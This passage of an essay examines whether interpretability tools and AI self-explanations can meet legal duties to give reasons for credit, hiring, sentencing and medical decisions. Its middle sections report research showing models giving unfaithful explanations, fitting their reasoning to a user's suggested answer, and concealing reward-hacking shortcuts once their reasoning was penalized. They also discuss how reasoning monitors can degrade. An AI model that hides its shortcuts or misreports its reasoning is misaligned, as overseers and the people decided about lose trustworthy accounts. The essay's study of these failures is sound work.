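The groups that developed these methods have become less ambitious about explaining everything. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a move away from reverse-engineering whole networks and toward solving particular problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, whose team now concentrates on safety work that could pay off within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, but translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already uses such translations in some of its monitoring, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

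One method of translation, the natural language autoencoder, replaces the list of sparse features with a written description. One language model turns an activation into text, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained the two models together, rewarding accurate rebuilding. The descriptions became more informative during training, although nothing explicitly rewarded them for being faithful or even understandable.

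The result is text, which is much easier to read than a graph. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that the older tools "don't speak for themselves". But text can make false claims, unlike a list of numbers. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a blog post on the method, warns of this and adds that the descriptions can vary with the layer examined. It recommends confirming them independently before treating them as audit findings.

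Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions revealed traits of users, such as gender or occupation, that a model could infer from context. This could help a validator who suspects that a credit model has inferred an applicant's sex from her purchases. It would not prove that the model used her sex, because a network can represent a fact without that fact affecting the score. To test this, the validator would have to change or suppress that information and see whether the score changed.

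In an information sheet for businesses, Anthropic writes that interpretability techniques "promise an audit trail" for decisions in industries such as financial services. Anthropic sells models to those industries, and its results do not yet deliver that trail. Interpretability also has to be more reliable for explaining refusals than for monitoring, because each applicant is owed an accurate reason, while a monitor that misses some misbehavior can still be useful alongside other safeguards.

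### Why a fluent reason may be false

Suppose a lender gives a language model the file of the woman with the $4,600 card balance. The model recommends refusal and, when asked why, writes that her balance is high relative to her limit and that she recently paid late. Both facts are in the file, and both are common reasons for refusing credit. But a model trained on thousands of similar explanations could write this one for any decision about her, even a random one. The explanation is plausible, but that doesn't establish that it describes what caused the recommendation. Jacovi and Goldberg draw this distinction between plausibility and faithfulness.

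Circuit tracing has shown that a model can give a false account of how it adds two numbers. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 and traced how it reached 95. One set of features estimated that the sum was near 92. Another computed the last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. The model then combined the two results. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. That method is correct, so checking the arithmetic would not have revealed that the account was false. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process.

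Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text doesn't always explain the decision. It can influence the decision, because the model's own words become input for what it writes next, or it can justify an answer already settled. In one test, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, although it had no means of calculating the cosine. When the user suggested that the answer was 4, the model worked backwards and gave the cosine as 0.8, the value needed to reach 4. When the researchers changed the suggestion, the reasoning changed to fit.

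A note such as "branch expects to decline" in a credit file could have the same effect. The model might refuse credit because of the note, then justify the refusal with respectable reasons from the rest of the file.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often models mention such influences. They planted hints in multiple-choice questions and looked at cases in which the hint had changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Newer models may behave differently, but if a lender's model disclosed a decisive factor at either rate, most of the letters affected by that factor would omit a principal reason.

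### Training can hide the real reason

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that reading a model's written reasoning is a promising way to catch misbehavior, but that developers could easily spoil it. An accident at Google, described by Dragan and Popa (2026) in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, supports the warning. In one training run, a penalty for shortcuts that earn a good grade without doing the task as intended was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

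According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during this run, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took but didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs fairly measure how many shortcuts it took, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common.

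The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Google also did a similar run in which the penalty no longer reached the written reasoning, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This makes the penalty the likely cause. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, adds that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is better than any current model at controlling what its reasoning shows.

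A bank could repeat this mistake with good intentions. If its compliance staff penalized a language model for citing postal codes, the model might stop citing them but continue to use them. The letters would look better, but discrimination would be harder to detect. That would defeat one of Congress's two purposes in requiring reasons.

Written reasoning may also become less informative without any such penalty. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warns more generally in its *Technical primer* (December 2026) that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. It had already made this point in a report in May.

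### What would support a principal reason

A lender can test the reasons a language model gives by changing one fact in the file and running the model again. If the model answers immediately with "approve" or "refuse", the lender can read off the probability of each answer before and after the change. If the model reasons in writing first, its answer may vary from run to run, so the lender has to run each version of the file many times and count the refusals. The table gives invented results for a model whose written explanation cited the card balance and the late payment.

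| Change to the file | Chance of refusal | Fall in log-odds of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | – |
| Balance reduced to 30% of the limit | 60% | 0.98 |
| Late payment removed | 78% | 0.12 |
| Different postal code | 50% | 1.39 |

The model's explanation cited the balance, which mattered, and the late payment, which hardly did, but it omitted the largest factor. A letter based on that explanation would violate Regulation B. The regulation applies to language models even though the bank supervisors' guidance, SR 26-2, excludes generative AI.

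Such tests can miss joint effects in any model. With a language model, the wording of a file can also affect the answer, so a lender would have to present the same facts in several ways and check that the main reasons stayed the same.

A model's own account would count as evidence only if the lender showed that it predicts these results. The factors the explanation mentions should affect the decision more than the factors it leaves out. The lender could also plant known influences in test files, as Chen and colleagues did, and count how often the explanations mention them. It would have to repeat these tests whenever the developer updated the model. An explanation method that passed would save little work, since the tests already identify the reasons.

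A trace of the internals would have to meet different conditions. The feature names would have to remain accurate on cases chosen to prove them wrong, such as late-night payments that have nothing to do with gambling. Suppressing a feature in the original network would have to lower the risk by roughly the amount the graph predicts. Ameisen and colleagues found that such predictions were reasonably good one layer later but much worse after many layers, and a refusal depends on the output of the final layer.

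The unexplained remainder would also have to be small compared with the reasons in the letter. Suppose a refused applicant's log-odds are 2.0 above an approved applicant's, and the trace attributes 0.9 to her balance, 0.3 to her late payment and 0.8 to error nodes. An unnamed factor within the 0.8 could matter more than the late payment. Even a remainder of zero could be the sum of two large effects that cancel out, and one of them might be a principal reason.

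No result so far shows a trace meeting these conditions for a credit decision. Tracing can still suggest what to test. If a description of a network's activations mentions an applicant's occupation, the lender can change the occupation in her file and see what happens to the score. A language model can also safely help word a letter if a separate, tested procedure has already chosen the reasons. Someone then only has to check that the letter names the same factors, which takes no knowledge of the model's internals.

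## Which other decisions call for traceable reasons

US law requires lenders to state the factors that produced a refusal, and they can use tests like these to identify those factors. For other decisions about people, the law may entitle the person to a reason, give a judge or doctor access to the basis of a result, require evidence that the system works, or require nothing specific. A traceable model is more useful for some of these duties than for others.

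### Credit scores under European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect a person. If a company makes such a decision because of a contract or with the person's consent, the person can demand human intervention, state their view and contest the outcome. They can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

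In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that these rules can apply to credit agencies. Agencies had seemed exempt because they only calculate scores, while the lender that refuses an applicant may not know how the agency arrived at the score. In the case before the court, a lender had turned down an applicant with a poor score from the German agency SCHUFA. The agency disclosed the score and outlined its method but withheld the weights as a trade secret. The court held that the score itself is an automated decision if the lender, in the words Górski quotes, "draws strongly" on it. The agency must then give the applicant its own explanation, whereas US law requires the lender to give reasons for a refusal.

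In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what that explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the assessment. The agency claimed trade secrecy and lost in court in 2019. It had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and had sent her information indicating that her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the assessment.

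She then had to go to court again to enforce the ruling. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who listed the minimum the agency should disclose:

- the personal data behind each factor
- the mathematical formula
- the value she had received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

This is close to a full description of a scorecard, with its bands and points. The expert also wanted a list of scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so she could check whether the agency was telling the truth.

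The Court of Justice did not adopt the list, but it held that she had a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because most people could not understand them. But a company cannot escape the duty by saying that its system is complex. The court suggested that the Vienna judges might accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

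The words "actually applied" come close to requiring faithfulness, as the commentary on Regulation B does. Dun & Bradstreet's account of equal weights would fail if the score the phone company received came from a different calculation. The court said the agency would have to explain the difference.

A counterfactual may protect an applicant less well than principal reasons do. In an earlier example, an applicant had three late payments but could have obtained her loan by cutting her utilization from 30% to 2%. A European lender that told her only about utilization would describe a real variation in her data but omit the late payments, which were the main cause of the refusal. This explanation would probably fall short, because the judgment also requires that she can understand which of her data the system used. However, a lender that added a plain list of inputs might comply without saying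 which mattered most. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says that she must also understand how the system used her data, which would rule out a bare list, but the release is not binding.

Before this judgment, national courts often accepted less explanation. According to Górski, an Amsterdam appeal court required only aggregate weights, which describe the model across all cases, and the Austrian Federal Administrative Court took a similar view. The Advocate General in the SCHUFA case also wanted reasons for the individual result. Disclosing only aggregate weights is now hard to defend, because the Court of Justice described a right to an explanation of both the mechanism and its result.

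The GDPR gives the applicant a separate right of access to her data, so the explanation does not have to let her verify them. If her credit limit had been mistyped, she would need access to her data to find the error and the explanation to help her judge whether it had affected the decision.

### Who may see a trade secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would compromise a company's trade secrets. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule. A company that claims secrecy must hand the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see.

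This procedure suits a scorecard well because a judge can confirm that the stated reasons follow from the table of points without showing the table to the applicant. For a neural network, the agency would also have to supply a way to run it, along with test results, and the judge would probably need an expert to interpret them.

### The new rules on consumer credit

EU countries had to apply the new Consumer Credit Directive from November 20, 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Published in OJ CCD II* (2023). Mondaq's *Consumer Credit Directive II* explains that when a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can obtain human intervention, a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, and a review of the decision.

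The threshold is lower than in the GDPR because automated processing only has to be part of the decision, so a lender cannot avoid the duty by having an employee make the final decision. But Górski finds the content of the explanation "anything but clear". It has to cover the logic, risks, significance and effects of the processing, which could mean anything from a general description of the model to an account of one applicant's score.

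Górski would resolve this by asking for a justification instead of a technical account. We expect a judge to set out the facts, the rules and an argument that connects them, not to report which neurons fired during the case. A bank that relies on a score should do the same, just as a judge who relies on an expert must do more than cite the expert's opinion. This is good advice about how to write the letter, but on its own it would let a bank defend a refusal with respectable reasons that had played no part in it, as the clerk who wrote "late payment" did, so the justification has to start from the factors that moved the score.

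### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes. This classification brings duties such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. They were due to start on August 2, 2026. Because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for credit scoring and the other uses listed in Annex III of the act.

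Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that an organization bases on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organization for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*).

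Article 86 applies from August 2, 2026, the AI Act's general starting date, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms is unchanged. The 2026 amendment postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The amendment also changed no article between Article 77 and Article 95.

In practice, the right may still have no effect until December 2027. It covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. A Council of the EU working paper on the original proposal took this view, reasoning that Article 6 does not apply while its section is postponed. The final text kept that postponement. A claimant could reply that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that the list already exists. The wording gives that argument some support, but the article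 also uses the term "high-risk", and a court would have to ignore the postponement to give that term any effect now.

The amended act applies to a system that was on the market before the postponed rules begin only if the system's design later changes significantly. A private company that keeps an old model unchanged could therefore argue that it owes no explanation under Article 86 even in 2028. Public authorities must make the systems they use comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not the design changes.

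This dispute hardly affects credit decisions, because Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. Górski concludes that credit scoring falls under the Consumer Credit Directive instead. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc similarly argues that Article 86 "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR. Article 86 could matter more to a job applicant who is rejected after a recruiter consults an AI ranking without relying on it strongly enough to trigger the GDPR.

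She might learn little from the explanation. Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a manual on the Austrian social ministry's website, notes that Article 86 does not specify what information a company must give. An employer might say that the software ranked her 80th of 100 and that the recruiter interviewed the top 20. This would accurately describe the system's role without explaining why she came 80th. If the ranking decided the outcome, the "main elements of the decision" ought to include whatever determined the ranking, but no court has yet had to rule on this.

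### Sentencing, parole and public employment

In the United States, the constitutional right to due process can require the state to give people a fair chance to challenge the evidence behind its decisions. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered Eric Loomis's six-year prison sentence. The sentencing judge had seen a report in which COMPAS, the commercial risk score, rated him as likely to offend again. Loomis objected that he could not challenge the score because its maker kept the weights secret.

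The court rejected Loomis's appeal. He could check the answers and public records that went into the score, and the judge had given other reasons for the sentence. But the court held that a score must not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that reports containing COMPAS scores must include a warning to judges about the scores' limits. The defendant thus receives the judge's reasons and some of the inputs to the score, but no account of how the program combined those inputs.

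The case of Glenn Rodriguez, a prisoner in New York, shows why access to the inputs may not be enough. A parole board denied him parole in 2016 despite a strong record of rehabilitation, after COMPAS had rated him high-risk, though he later won release on parole. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler reported that he found a wrong answer to one question on his form. He could not show how much it had raised his score because he did not know the weights. With a published scorecard, he could have calculated the difference himself. The authorities could also have settled the matter without revealing the weights by running the program again with the right answer.

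Houston's school district used a private company's statistical model to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and it could dismiss teachers with low scores. The company kept its program secret, and even the district could not verify the scores. In 2017 a federal court allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check whether their scores were right. The district later settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores that the teachers could not independently test.

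The Houston model also made errors hard to correct. Each teacher's score depended on data about other teachers and their pupils, so correcting one record meant rerunning the whole analysis, which could change everyone's results. A credit model that compares each applicant with a table of past borrowers may have the same weakness.

The two judgments differ partly because Loomis's judge gave reasons that could support the sentence without the score, whereas the score itself was the reason a low-scoring teacher faced dismissal. A separate rationale protects people only if the official actually forms one. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, automated risk assessments contributed to discrimination against families, and Górski cites research in which officials followed the results because the "computer said so". A post-hoc explanation of such a score would give the official something to consider,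 but the person affected would still need a way to test it.

### Medical software and the case for validation

In the United States, a doctor's ability to check a recommendation helps determine how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software that produced it. Under a 2016 law, software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyze medical images or certain signals, it must work with medical information such as patient records, and it must advise a health professional. The professional must also be able to review the basis for the recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on it. The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026, but the conditions remain in the statute.

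A program that recommends a drug by applying a published guideline can easily meet the last condition, because it shows the patient's test results and the relevant rule, and the doctor can check both. A network that predicts sepsis could display the five measurements with the largest SHAP shares. The doctor could confirm that the measurements were correct, but not that the network had combined them sensibly, so it is doubtful that the list would be enough.

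Software that fails the test is generally regulated as a medical device rather than banned, and for many devices the developer must give the FDA evidence of safety and effectiveness. Software that reads X-rays is regulated this way however good its explanations are. The law therefore accepts evidence of performance when the doctor cannot follow the software's reasoning.

In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that doctors cannot use existing explanation methods to decide whether to trust a prediction about one patient. A saliency map may highlight part of a lung without revealing what the network responded to there. A doctor who sees a sign of pneumonia in that area will naturally assume that the network responded to it too. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough validation on varied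 groups of patients, and they see explanations as more useful to developers and auditors looking for faults. Medicine already relies to some extent on evidence that a treatment works without an explanation of how, since doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it relieved pain.

The pneumonia study that Caruana and colleagues revisited shows how validation can miss a dangerous mistake. Its models would have scored better on past records for treating asthma as a sign of low risk, even at other hospitals, as long as those hospitals gave asthmatic patients the same intensive care. A trial in which doctors acted on the predictions might have exposed the mistake, but it would have put patients at risk. People found it by reading a model. Rudin's objection also applies here, because a hospital that distrusts post-hoc explanations can sometimes use an interpretable model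 instead, though this is much harder for X-rays than for tables of test results.

The argument for validation is much weaker in lending. A model may be accurate across a million applicants and still refuse one of them because of a mistyped limit. Doctors often find out whether a diagnosis was right, but a lender never learns whether someone it refused would have repaid. The error may come to light only if the applicant objects, and she can't do that without knowing why she was refused.

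### Hiring and insurance

Hiring rules often protect groups of applicants better than they inform individuals. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary, and notify candidates in advance. The law doesn't require employers to give rejected candidates an explanation. In the EU, a recital of the GDPR lists online recruitment without human intervention as an example of an automated decision, so a candidate rejected by software alone can demand an explanation. The AI Act's main duties for fields including employment now start in December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

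Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI was more ambitious. It covered decisions on jobs, loans, insurance and housing, among others. Its text entitled anyone who received an adverse decision to the principal reasons, including how the AI system had contributed, and to a chance to correct wrong data and appeal. But the legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026, and its terms remained in dispute. The 2024 text is therefore a useful model for such a duty, but not a reliable guide to Colorado employers' current obligations.

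US insurers may face state rules on top of the notices that the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires. A separate Colorado law from 2021 forbids insurers to use outside consumer data or algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate, and requires them to explain to the state regulator how they test for such discrimination. An insurer could satisfy the regulator with statistics on thousands of customers and still be unable to explain a single customer's premium. The EU's AI Act classifies AI used to price life and health insurance as high-risk, but not AI used to price car insurance, so a driver who wants an explanation of an automated decision must usually rely on the GDPR.

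### The duties compared

The last column of the table assumes that someone has tested the explanation against the model that made the decision.

| Decision | Duty | Who receives the reason | Could a post-hoc explanation meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US credit refusal | Give specific, accurate principal reasons | Applicant | Yes |
| EU credit refusal involving automated processing | Explain the assessment clearly, including its logic and effects | Applicant; a court or authority may see trade secrets | Yes, if an ordinary person can understand it |
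| EU job rejection based on a high-risk AI system | Explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, probably from December 2027 | Candidate, on request | Probably |
| Criminal sentence in Wisconsin that takes account of COMPAS | Give reasons that do not depend on the score, and warn the judge of its limits | Defendant | No; the judge needs independent reasons |
| Dismissal of a public employee over a score, as in Houston | Allow a meaningful challenge to the score | Employee | Not alone; the employee must be able to check the score |
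| US clinical software outside the device rules | Let the professional review the basis of each recommendation | Doctor or other health professional | Doubtful for a deep network |
| US medical device that uses AI | Usually, show that it is safe and effective | FDA, which receives evidence instead of a reason | No explanation of each result required |
| Automated hiring tool in New York City | Audit for bias, publish a summary and notify candidates | Nobody; the public sees the audit summary | No individual reason required |
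| US insurance price raised because of a consumer report | Notify the customer; disclose key factors if a credit score was used | Customer | Yes, for the key factors |
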